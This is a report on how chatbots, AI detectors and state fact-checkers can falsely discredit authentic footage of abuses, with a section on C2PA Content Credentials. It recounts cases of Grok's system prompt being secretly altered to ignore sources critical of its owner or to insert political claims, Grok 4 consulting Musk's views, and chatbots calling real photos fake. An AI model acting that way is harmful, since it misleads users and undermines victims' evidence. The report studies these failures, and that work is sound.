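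A direct test would use recordings of abuses that investigators had already authenticated. Researchers could ask a chatbot, in the government's language and in English, whether each recording is authentic, then ask again with the government's pages blocked. Any change in the chatbot's answers would show how much those pages had affected them.

Without such a test, an invented example can at least show how retrieval might go wrong. Suppose police shoot a man at a roadblock in a small town, and a bystander posts a 20-second video in which the man's hands are empty. People ask a chatbot whether the video is real.

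At hour 1, the police have published a statement that the man was armed, and two news agencies have summarised it. The chatbot's search finds these three pages, all originating with the police, and none about the video. It should answer that nobody has independently confirmed or refuted the footage. It might instead say that the video contradicts credible reports, or treat the lack of coverage as a sign of fakery, as GPT-5 did with the Reuters photograph from Gaza. At this point the police have only issued a press release, which may be true, and have not tried to manipulate the chatbot's sources.

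By day 2, a ministry spokesman has called the video AI-generated, and nine news sites have reported his remark. Most attribute it properly, but their headlines contain the words "video" and "AI-generated", so they closely match what people are asking. A local newspaper has interviewed two witnesses, but the chatbot can't read the article because it is behind a paywall. The search now finds 12 pages that repeat the official account, and a chatbot that summarizes them carelessly could turn one man's denial into "multiple sources report that the video is AI-generated".

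In week 2, investigators match the video to the street and find a second recording from another angle. Two new, freely available pages describe their work, bringing the total to 14. If the chatbot read five of these at random, it would miss both new pages about 40 percent of the time. Real search engines don't choose at random, and one that favours recent, detailed pages would probably find them. But if the investigators published only in English, someone who asks in the local language may still get only the official account.

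## How owners and governments can control the checker itself

In the roadblock example, the police could game the chatbot's answer only from outside, through the pages its search found. The company that runs the chatbot can change the answer directly, and so can a government with enough power over that company, which would be capture.

The laws, incidents and studies below show that owners and governments can control what chatbots say and have done so for political purposes. None of them shows a state ordering a general chatbot to call authentic footage of abuse fake. Such an order would probably be secret, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has given one.

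A chatbot has five main points of control. Applied to the roadblock video, they could work like this:

| Point of control | Who holds it | What it could do to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, or a state that regulates training data | Make the model more inclined to believe the police |
| Standing instructions | The company running the chatbot | Tell it to treat the video as unverified or AI-made |
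| Choice of sources | The company or agency running the chatbot | Leave out the newspaper that interviewed the witnesses |
| Refusals | The company, often because a law requires them | Give no answer about the shooting |
| Bans and licences | The government | Leave people with only the chatbots that follow its rules |

Whoever runs a detector chooses its training pictures and its cut-off for calling a picture fake. They can also overrule it on a single file, as the company behind AI or Not did with the photograph of the burned body. That correction was reasonable, but a company could overrule a correct result just as easily. Software that checks provenance credentials relies on a list of trusted signers. Whoever keeps the list could remove a news agency or camera maker, and the software would then stop recognising that signer's credentials, though this is a possibility rather than a reported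 practice.

### Standing instructions

Before a user's question reaches a chatbot, the company adds its own instructions, usually called the system prompt, on how the model should behave and what it should prefer. Most users never see these instructions, and the company can rewrite them in minutes without retraining the model.

In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's instructions telling it to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Musk owned xAI, the company that developed Grok. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone. He also said that the company removed it once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. Babuschkin thought the episode showed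 that the system worked, because users could read the instructions. The Decoder (2025) was more critical, since the instructions also told Grok never to display them. Babuschkin said this was meant to keep them from appearing in answers by accident.

The line removed the evidence on one side without specifying what Grok should conclude. An instruction to ignore sources that accuse the police of killing unarmed people would work the same way on the roadblock video. The chatbot's answer would favour the police even if every page it cited were genuine.

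Somebody changed Grok's instructions again on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. For several hours, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and the streaming service Max with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted. Newsday (2025) describes a test by the computer scientist Jen Golbeck, who shared a photograph she had taken at a dog show and asked, "is this true?", a question people also ask about war footage. Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was highly controversial.

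404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that someone had bypassed its review process. It promised further checks to stop employees from changing Grok's instructions without review, and it began publishing the instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

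Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response badly, so it appeared much more often than intended. If she is right, people noticed the change because of that mistake. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about one video, only people asking about that video would have seen the result, and they might have taken it for one of Grok's ordinary errors.

xAI blamed employees for both changes. In the following months the owner's own wishes were easier to see. When Grok said in June that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" answers. Fortune (2025) reports that users soon noticed a shift to the right, including an answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", for which Grok cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.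 On another occasion, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk said he would "fix that by morning". According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), the new answer was low fertility rates, which is Musk's own view.

The New York Times tested how much xAI's instructions affected Grok's answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the instructions xAI had in place on different dates. By 11 July, xAI's updates to the instructions had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version of Grok, which ran without these instructions,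 gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

Because the reporters deliberately varied the instructions, their test is better evidence that instructions change a model's answers than a comparison of old and new posts. It also shows that instructions can't change every answer. But the questions were about political opinions and disputes, so the test doesn't measure how far an instruction would shift a verdict on a photograph. The effect might be larger for a very recent killing, because the model has learned nothing about it in training that could counter the instruction.

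Publishing the instructions helps outsiders catch such changes, but only if the published text is the one in use. xAI keeps a public collection of instructions for its chat assistant and for the Grok account on X. In July 2025, after Grok praised Hitler, the company blamed instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. Simon Willison, a software developer, found that this line had never appeared in the public collection. He recommended that xAI update the collection automatically, since its manual process was clearly not good enough.

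A chatbot can give odd answers without anyone having changed its instructions. In November 2025, Grok's answers began to describe Musk as fitter than LeBron James and as intelligent as Leonardo da Vinci. Musk said users had manipulated it with their prompts. This is at least plausible, because many people were by then competing to get the silliest compliment. And when X's head of product publicly told Grok to correct its answer about the fire in Tehran, it refused. He was writing to it as any user could, which gave him less control than changing its standing instructions would have.

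### Training and refusals

A model can favour its owner without being instructed to. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects such as immigration. Grok's official instructions didn't mention his opinions, according to The Decoder, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no views of its own, and had therefore searched for the company's. The company then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

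This matters for footage because a chatbot's owner may have a position on the event shown. If the owner has told millions of followers that a video is staged, a model with this tendency could repeat the claim without anyone at the company intending it.

In China, the state directly regulates how AI models are trained and what answers they give. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that harms the national image or undermines social stability, as well as false and harmful information. Even an authentic video of police beating a prisoner could harm the national image.

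The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, sets a numerical limit for such prohibitions. Before collecting training data from a source, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect anything from that source. The standard counts a whole web domain as one source, so if 6 of 100 sampled articles on a news site fail, the company may not collect anything from the site. After collecting data, the company must check each source again and filter whatever remains. State control of the media already increases the share of official text in training data, and these rules could increase it further.

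Once the model is running, at least 90 percent of its sampled output must be free of all 31 kinds of risk listed in the standard. The chatbot must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal and unhealthy information, and answer all others. Under the standard, companies should also bring answers closer to scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". That is reasonable for a question about vaccines, but after a police shooting in a country with a controlled press, the mainstream perception may be the police account.

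It is unclear how strictly the authorities apply all this. The standard is formally a recommendation, though officials can use it when they register chatbots that could influence public opinion. Its translators at Georgetown University doubt that the stricter parts are enforceable while Chinese companies are competing so hard. These requirements on training data and output seem more likely to make a chatbot avoid the subject than call genuine footage fake, which they don't require.

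*Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek often replies that sensitive Chinese subjects are beyond its scope. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censor the war in Ukraine and, more surprisingly, Chinese domestic politics. Chinese models also restrict discussion of Russian politics. Russian models often refuse to answer, citing temporary restrictions or neutrality, while Chinese models tend to repeat the official account. Asmolov calls the evidence partial, and some of it comes from small experiments by journalists.

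Refusing to assess a recording does less damage to the recording's credibility than falsely labeling it fake, because nobody can post a screenshot of "I can't discuss this" as proof that a video is AI-generated. But a refusal leaves the official denial unchallenged, and people who can't get the recording confirmed may decide that the abuse didn't happen.

### Checkers that rely on official sources

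On 28 January 2025 Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, launched the Artificial Intelligence Fact-check Assistant (AIFA), a government-built chatbot that people can consult on WhatsApp in Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. New Straits Times reports that the country's communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, leads the project. AIFA compares what users send it with sources the government considers reliable, and Fahmi said its purpose was to give the public "verified information from authorities".

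His reasons, he told Malay Mail (2025) and other media at the launch, were that Malaysians of all backgrounds get news through WhatsApp and forward messages without checking them, and that some of these messages look official but are fake. In 2024 the regulator asked online platforms to remove 19,546 items that it considered fake news, and they removed 17,245 (88 percent).

Free Malaysia Today's *CIJ wants ‘disinformation’ to be clearly defined for Aifa chatbot* gives the objections of the Centre for Independent Journalism, a Malaysian press freedom group. Its director, Wathshlah Naidu, wanted the government to define "disinformation" so that it couldn't use the chatbot to control which account of events prevails. She warned against letting the government, and the regulator in particular, become the only judge of what is true, and against the chatbot labelling legitimate news false. She asked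 for audits, openness about AIFA's data, and an independent body with members from several sectors to oversee the chatbot and settle disputes. She also noted that Malaysia's data protection law exempts the government, which matters to anyone thinking of sending the chatbot evidence against the police.

AIFA accepted only text at first, so it couldn't examine a video, though the ministry planned to add images and video. Somebody could still have typed in a claim that police had shot an unarmed man. If AIFA relied only on official sources, a police denial would have been enough for it to reject the claim. This is a risk in the design, and none of these reports describes it happening. It is also unclear from the reports whether an AIFA answer can lead the regulator to request a post's removal, but the same agency runs AIFA and requests removals.

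There is a good case for official checkers, because scammers can use a forged message from the tax office to empty people's bank accounts within hours, and nobody can expose the forgery faster than the tax office. Governments also hold records that journalists can't see, such as duty rosters, custody registers and post-mortem reports. The BBC needed three months to work out when and where the Cameroonian killings happened, while the army could presumably have looked up which patrols were near Zelevet that spring. The government was very well placed to confirm the video, but its minister denied it. A chatbot like AIFA could therefore be very reliable at confirming that the police issued a statement, but still be a poor guide to whether the statement is true.

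Russia is the clearest example of state-backed fact-checkers rejecting genuine evidence of killings. WarOnFakes, the site that disputed the satellite image of bodies in Bucha, is state-backed, according to Asmolov. It uses the language of fact-checking to endorse claims that suit the official account and dismiss others as manipulation. Another state-backed site, Lapsha.Media, invites users to share their own analysis of supposed fakes. During the pandemic, a project called Coronafake had users collect news reports that contradicted official figures, including the number of deaths. People wrote and selected this material, so these projects show how a state may want a checker to behave, but they are not evidence that a state has made a chatbot behave that way.

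The head of the Russian state news agency TASS told a media forum in Beijing that the Global Fact-Checking Network, which the Russian state sponsors, uses AI to identify false information and its sources. Asmolov treats the remark as a statement of intent rather than evidence that such a system works. If such a system does work and draws on articles like those of WarOnFakes, it could present the mistaken claim about the missing Maxar image to users as an automated finding, without showing who first made the claim.

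Owners of private chatbots can select sources too. Tommaso Canetta, an Italian fact-checker, told DW (*How trustworthy are AI fact checks?*, 2025) that Musk's support for Trump created a clear danger of political control over Grok's information "diet". The February 2025 instruction had already controlled Grok's sources on a small scale.

Asmolov would prefer chatbots to stop ruling on what is true and instead explain how different sides interpret an event, since a state would gain less from controlling such a tool. He says chatbots should keep verified facts separate from disputed interpretations, and that the idea is largely untested. This approach seems better suited to arguments about who is to blame for a war than about whether a video is genuine. A minister who calls real footage fake is disputing a fact, and a chatbot that presented his denial as one of several perspectives would make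 it look stronger than it is.

### Laws that decide whose verdict counts

India's government tried to give its own fact-checks legal force. In April 2023 it amended its internet rules so that it could appoint a unit to identify "fake or false or misleading" online content about the central government's business. A platform that kept such content up risked losing its protection from liability for what users post. The unit, which would have answered to the same government that commands the army, could have ruled on footage of soldiers abusing civilians.

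The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, where two judges disagreed in January 2024. Justice Neela Gokhale, who would have upheld it, accepted that the government was best placed to supply the facts about its own business. Justice Gautam Patel thought the rule made the government the judge in its own case. The government appointed its unit in March, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later.

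A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, broke the tie in September 2024 and found the rule unconstitutional. He agreed with Patel that the terms "fake", "false" and "misleading" were too vague, and that the state isn't responsible for ensuring that citizens receive only information its own unit considers true. He also saw no good reason to police a statement online that could appear freely in print. The ruling concerned human fact-checkers and platforms, but the objection to a party judging its own case would apply at least as well to an official chatbot whose verdicts platforms had to obey.

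Governments can also decide which chatbots people may use. Asmolov reports that the Russian government has begun drafting a law to ban Western models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Russians checking whether a video from Ukraine was genuine would then have to rely largely on models that avoid discussing the war. Other governments have blocked Grok for reasons unrelated to checking footage. A Turkish court ordered a block in July 2025 after Grok insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual deepfakes. Sexual deepfakes are a good reason for a government to act, but a company that has seen such blocks may soften its chatbot's answers about a government without being ordered to, and outsiders would have trouble detecting that.

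The United States has used its power as a customer to set rules for language models. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the company broke these terms, the company may have to pay to remove the model.

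The order is much narrower than the Chinese rules. It covers only models that agencies buy, and it tells officials to let companies comply by disclosing the models' instructions or other documentation. Taken literally, its truth-seeking principle would help the witness at the roadblock, because in the first hours the chatbot would have to say that nobody had confirmed or refuted the video. But the administration decides which judgments are ideological, and it is also a party to disputes about footage, as it was in Minneapolis. Companies often sell agencies the same underlying models that the public uses, so a change they make to keep a contract could affect the answers everyone gets.

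A government contract can also give a chatbot's owner an interest in the verdict. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that the American military had used a government version of Grok in operations against Iran. There is no evidence that this work influenced the public version's wrong answers about Minab. Grok had made similar mistakes before the war, so ordinary error is the likelier explanation.

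## Experiments on whether calling true evidence fake works

A government gains little from calling genuine footage fake unless the accusation changes what people think, whether it comes from a chatbot the government controls or from a minister. Case reports can't show whether such accusations work, because nobody knows what the audience would have believed otherwise. Researchers can test this in an experiment by showing everyone the same genuine material, choosing at random who also sees the accusation, and comparing what the groups believe.

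### Scandals in text and on video

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, report five such experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an offensive remark. Some watched a clip of about ten seconds, while others read a transcript of it. In most of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. (The researchers wrote these denials themselves and told participants so at the end.)

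The researchers tested two kinds of denial. In one, the politician appealed to general uncertainty, saying "you can’t know what’s true these days with so much misinformation out there". They based this partly on officials' denials of state abuses. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia in 2017 as "fake photos", and Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, answered an Amnesty International report with "You can forge anything these days". In the other, the politician blamed opponents for the story, which gave supporters somebody to rally against.

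Both denials raised support for the politician among people who had read about the scandal. In the first experiment, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.19 standard deviations and the rallying message by 0.15. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, the gains were 0.24 and 0.21. (A gain of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.) In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who read the transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw either denial. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

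Among people who watched the clip, the appeal to uncertainty produced no detectable gain in either experiment. The rallying message produced none in 2021 but a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. That gain could be luck. Even if neither denial had any effect on people who saw the video, four independent tests would have roughly a 10 percent chance of producing at least one statistically significant gain. The result could also reflect the later experiment's different survey company or its timing just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. Greater awareness of deepfakes is another possible explanation, as the share of people who had never heard of them had fallen from 22 to 8 percent.

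The comparison between text and video is also imperfect because the two groups were told different things. People who saw the clip read that it was a deepfake, which implies that somebody had made the effort to fake it, while people who read the transcript were told only that the story was false, which is easier to accept.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from people no longer believing the scandal. Three of the experiments found no significant drop in belief, but their question about whether the story was true was rather vague. In another, participants were asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Among those who saw no denial, 44 percent thought so, compared with 36 percent after the appeal to uncertainty and 35 percent after the rallying message. Some people may have rewarded the politician for fighting back while still believing the report.

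The liar's dividend depends on people knowing about fakes, so isolating it requires comparing a claim of fakery with a plain denial. Schiff and colleagues made this comparison in a text-only experiment with 2,996 people. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologising by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than a plain "I didn't say it" by only 0.06, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So it's possible that politicians would have gained about as much from lying before deepfakes existed. It's also possible that plain denials work better now than they used to, because listeners think of fakes without prompting.

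In one experiment, a fact check that rejected the politician's claim appeared to remove the benefit of making it. This is encouraging, but even without the fact check the benefit was only 0.08 standard deviations and borderline significant.

### A video denial compared with an apology

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, argue that the conclusion about video was premature. In an online study in early 2024, they showed each participant a real clip of an American state politician slurring words during a speech, either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic representative in Connecticut. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk, then read either an apology or a statement that the clip was a deepfake. The final sample was 182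 people, mostly students, recruited in German.

Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated. On a scale where 4 meant undecided and higher scores meant manipulated, Phelan's clip averaged 5.2 after the deepfake claim and 4.1 after the apology. Comey's averaged 4.1 and 3.3. So even after a false denial, people on average were undecided about Comey's genuine video and only leaned towards thinking Phelan's was manipulated.

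This result can be reconciled with the American one because the two studies compared denial with different responses. Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology and had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so the difference of 1.2 points combines any benefit from lying with any harm from confessing. Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video with silence and never with an apology. Denial could therefore work no better than silence but still much better than an apology.

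The German study adds evidence that a denial can change how people judge the recording itself, though the comparison is again with an apology. In an exploratory analysis, the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about 0.2 points of the 1.2-point benefit. The rest could have come from the damage done by apologising.

The German participants also had less background knowledge. They did not vote in Texas or Connecticut and mostly did not know the politicians, while half of the clips in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants. Most people outside Cameroon who saw the 2018 video of the killings knew nothing about the soldiers or the place, so in this respect the German study may be closer to their situation.

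### Warnings that spread to true material

Officials can create doubt, and so can schools, newsrooms and platforms when they warn people about fakes. A general warning might make people reject true material along with false.

Wack and Warren summarise survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024) in which fact-checking, media literacy training and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. In a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, Pfänder and Altay (2025) found that people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news.

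Participants in such studies know that some of the items may be false, so they may be more suspicious than they would be when scrolling on their phones. Not every experiment finds this tendency. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Thinking Smart*, found that their 988 participants were more likely to judge news articles true than false when no fact-check was present. Doubt probably depends a good deal on what people are looking at and what someone has just told them about it.

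Labelling a particular fake seems to affect belief in other pictures differently from a general warning. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. Some participants saw three of the AI pictures labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". The researchers asked whether each event had really happened. Labels lowered belief in the pictures that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in the unlabelled pictures by 0.06.

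Labelling some fakes made people trust the real photographs slightly more, presumably because they took the lack of a label as a sign that a picture was real. It may also have made them trust unlabelled fakes more, but the study was too small to tell. The benefit depends on the right pictures being labelled, since mistakenly labelling a real photograph as fake would presumably reduce trust in it by more than it raised trust in the unlabelled photographs around it.

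### Confirming that something is true

If people often doubt true reports, a fact-checker could help by confirming them. Wack and Warren cite research by Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), which used material about the Olympics and found that confirming accurate content can strengthen belief in it. In a survey experiment in four countries, Aruguete and colleagues (2024) found that people were also more willing to engage with a correction when it confirmed a claim than when it refuted one.

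There is little evidence because researchers have neglected the question almost as much as fact-checkers have. A well-known 2020 meta-analysis of fact-checking was meant to include favourable verdicts, but there were too few studies of them to analyse. Many experiments include true items only as filler between the false ones.

Confirming that a video is authentic probably works best before people take sides. Someone who has never heard that the video is fake needs only to learn that investigators have matched it to a street, while someone who has already shared the accusation would have to admit a mistake. But a confirmation could also introduce the accusation to people who hadn't heard it, and studies of ordinary true news can't show how large that risk is for footage of a killing.

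### When a checker makes the false accusation

A detector's score or a fact-checker's verdict might damage the credibility of authentic evidence more than a minister's denial would, because the minister has an obvious motive, while the score or verdict seems to come from someone with no stake in the dispute.

*It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) describes an experiment that comes close to this situation. In it, 788 Dutch people watched an authentic video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Commission official, speaking about the European Union's Green Deal on climate policy. Some then read one of two fabricated fact-checks. One called statements in the video inaccurate, and the other called the video a deepfake, in which "the makers used AI to make Timmermans say things he never said". The Russian site WarOnFakes used much the same tactic against the satellite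 image of Bucha, although that case may have involved a real mistake.

Calling the real video inaccurate and calling it a deepfake both made it less credible. In a pretest with 108 people, it scored 4.37 for credibility on a seven-point scale without a fact-check, 3.84 after the claim of inaccuracy and 3.78 after the deepfake claim. In the main experiment, the video was still less credible three days later. An accusation that people first saw after three days also reduced its credibility, so an official who needs time to arrange a friendly fact-check may lose little by waiting.

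People found the deepfake accusation less credible than the milder one, but both reduced the video's credibility by about the same amount. An accusation can apparently create doubt even when many people don't find it very convincing. Support for the Green Deal did not change.

These results also have weaknesses. The credibility score combined accuracy with authenticity, so some people may have doubted Timmermans' claims about the climate rather than the recording. The data were also noisy, since two groups that had seen the same thing in the first round gave significantly different ratings.

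An "AI-Generated" label is closer still to a tool's verdict. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the European Union. They told participants that a platform used a system to label pictures that might be AI-made. Everyone judged the claims in 24 social media posts, which paired true and false claims with real and AI-made pictures. For one group, the researchers deliberately put the label on some of the real pictures.

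The wrong labels had no statistically significant effect on belief in true claims with real pictures. This is weak evidence that wrong labels are harmless, because each participant saw only two such posts with a wrong label, and the researchers compared averages over all six posts of that type. On false claims with AI pictures, a label raised the share of correct answers from 82.1 to 84.9 percent. If a wrong label on a real picture lowered the share by the same amount, the six-post average would fall by less than one percentage point, which would be very hard to detect.

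People believed a true claim less when its AI-made illustration was correctly labeled "AI-Generated". They seem to have read the label as "false", although it described only how the picture was made. An accurate label on the AI-enhanced picture of the fire near Erbil airport would cause the same problem, because the fire was real.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held group discussions before the survey, and several participants were surprised that a real picture could get a label. Many thought that labelling a real picture was less serious than failing to label a fake, because other pictures of the same event would usually exist. One group changed its mind after considering historic photographs, such as those of the Holocaust. The assumption that other pictures exist also fails when a bystander has taken the only picture of a shooting.

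None of these experiments showed people genuine footage of an abuse together with a detector's wrong score or a chatbot's wrong answer, though this is the most needed test. There are good reasons to expect an effect, since chatbot fact checks changed people's beliefs in the experiment by Renault and colleagues, and inaccurate fact checks can make people worse at judging headlines. But people can't see the event in a written headline, and someone who has watched a video of a man being shot may trust it over a detector's score.

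Such a test could use recordings that investigators have already authenticated, with five groups of viewers. One would see only the footage. The others would also see an official denial, a detector's false score, a chatbot's false answer, or the denial and the score together. The last group would show whether a screenshot makes a minister more convincing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 700 people in each, or 3,500 in all. They should also return a week later, after explaining the error to half of each group, to see whether a correction undoes the damage. (They would have to explain it to the other half afterwards, and warn everyone about the footage beforehand.)

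### How reassuring the video results are

The American video results are the best evidence that fears about the liar's dividend are overstated. In three of four tests, people who had watched a video of a politician saying something offensive did not become more supportive when the politician called the video a deepfake. The conditions also favoured the denial, because participants heard it immediately and nobody responded to it. Outside an experiment, many people would never hear the denial or would forget it.

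However, most people read about a video of an atrocity rather than watch it, often because newsrooms won't broadcast a killing. The text results, where denials worked consistently, may describe these readers better. If so, a human rights report that describes footage is more vulnerable to denial than the footage itself, and Assad's remark was a reply to a report.

The scandals were also mild, and Schiff and colleagues raise the severity of the scandal as an open question. People may be less willing to let an official dismiss a massacre than a rude remark, but they may also have a stronger wish to believe that their own army is innocent. The politicians in the clips were public figures, so viewers could compare their faces and voices with other recordings, which they can't do with an unknown soldier on an unnamed road. The study used politicians who had left office so as not to influence real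 elections.

The American experiments may also be out of date, because they ended in November 2022, before convincing AI video was widely available. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) gives some idea of what viewers now assume. After a test with real and AI-generated pictures, participants said which answer they leaned towards when they couldn't decide. "AI-generated" was the choice of 70 percent of those who had judged everyday scenes and 89 percent of those who had judged more unusual ones. These figures are probably too high for ordinary life, since the participants had just looked at a series of fakes. They also felt somewhat or very certain about 52 percent of original pictures but only 23 percent of pictures that had been digitised a second time, as much war footage has been by the time it reaches viewers.

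The evidence from 2021 and 2022 suggests that a denial alone achieves little against a clear clip of a well-known person. It would be rash to assume the same for a blurred clip of strangers in 2026, particularly if the denial comes with a detector's score. The German and Dutch results are reasons to expect some effect in that case, but they don't show how large it would be.

### Delay and exhausted witnesses

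In all these experiments, the harm consists of a change in somebody's answers. An accusation of fakery can do damage without changing any.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that calling evidence fake can have procedural value at the International Criminal Court even if it never persuades the judges. The paper calls this kind of objection "synthetic doubt". For example, a commander confronted with a recording of an unlawful order may say that somebody cloned the voice. The prosecution may then have to find the original file, trace everyone who handled it and pay for an expert. If the court accepts the recording a year later, the commander would have had another year in his post, but a survey of the judges would show no effect on belief.

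Investigators outside court also have to spend time proving that evidence is authentic. Most people who saw the 2018 video from Cameroon may have believed it from the start, but the BBC's team still had to prove where and when the killings took place, and couldn't spend that time on another case.

The burden on witnesses is harder to document. Suppose a woman films soldiers shooting her neighbour and tells a reporter what she saw. Then a screenshot circulates of a detector rating her video 90 percent likely to be AI-generated. The reporter calls back to ask about her phone, a human rights group asks for the original file, and a lawyer asks for a signed statement about how she recorded it. Each request is reasonable, but each makes her relive the shooting and may expose her to the soldiers. If she stops answering, the case may lose its only witness, even if everyone who asked believed her.

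Researchers could measure these harms by following cases instead of surveying viewers. They could record how many days pass between an accusation and the opening of an inquiry, how often investigators have to return to the same witness, and how many witnesses withdraw. Comparing disputed recordings with similar undisputed ones would be difficult, because the gravest cases attract the most denials. Even a rough count would include witnesses who stopped answering, whom surveys of viewers' beliefs leave out.

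## Protecting recordings before they are challenged

Investigators often have to keep questioning a witness because nobody wrote down the answers at the time. Witnesses, newsrooms and archives can record much of this information before anyone claims a recording is fake. Technology companies have focused mostly on attaching signed histories to files, but evidence from outside the recording has worked better so far.

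### How Content Credentials work

The C2PA standard for Content Credentials is at version 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). Suppose a camera that supports the standard photographs a policeman raising a baton. Version 2.3 of the specification, published in January, describes what happens next (C2PA, 2026).

The camera first gathers statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. They can include the camera model, the location and a small preview image.

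The camera then runs the image data through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash. The camera stores the hash among the assertions to tie them to that specific picture.

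Next, the camera lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only a holder of the private key can produce it. The public key comes in a certificate whose issuer vouches for the signer, the same kind of certificate that web browsers use to recognise a bank's website. A time-stamping service can also confirm that this exact file existed by a certain moment. C2PA (2025) explains that a camera can sign without an internet connection and that its owner can add the time stamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired. That would help during a shutdown like Iran's, although a time stamp added three weeks later would show only that the file existed by then.

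If someone opens the photograph in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a second record to the camera's. The new record begins with an "opened" action that points to the original, lists the edits, and has its own hash and signature. AI sharpening should appear as an "enhanced" action with a code for the use of AI, while the record of a fully AI-generated picture begins with "created". C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) adds that a program can mark which region AI changed. For the sharpened picture of the fire near Erbil airport, such a record would have shown that someone opened an existing picture and enhanced it, whereas the SynthID check showed only that Google AI had been used.

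Badly designed software could still miss this distinction. The standard has one code for pictures created entirely by AI and another for pictures that AI corrected or enhanced, yet C2PA's own example of an enhanced file uses the "created entirely" code. The code belongs to the enhancement step, so software that reads the whole sequence of steps can interpret the file correctly, but software that searches only for the code would report a real photograph as AI-generated.

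To check a file, software recomputes the hash from the picture, compares it with the hash in the latest record and tests the signature. It then looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list. "Valid" means the file and its record are intact but the signer may not be on the list, while "Trusted" means the signer is also on the list. Once an edit has changed the pixels, the camera's older hash no longer matches the picture. The record can still show that an original existed, but finding out exactly what the edit changed requires the original file.

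### What a valid credential leaves open

Even a "Trusted" result is evidence only of the file's origin and recorded history, not of what the scene means. The camera would also sign footage of a staged beating or a photograph of a screen showing an AI video.

A signature also helps little when people distrust the signer. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) mentions a video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop that many people online dismissed as a deepfake, although the available signs confirmed it was authentic. A signature from his office would have shown that his office released the video, which the doubters presumably already believed. A camera's signature would have been better evidence if they trusted the camera.

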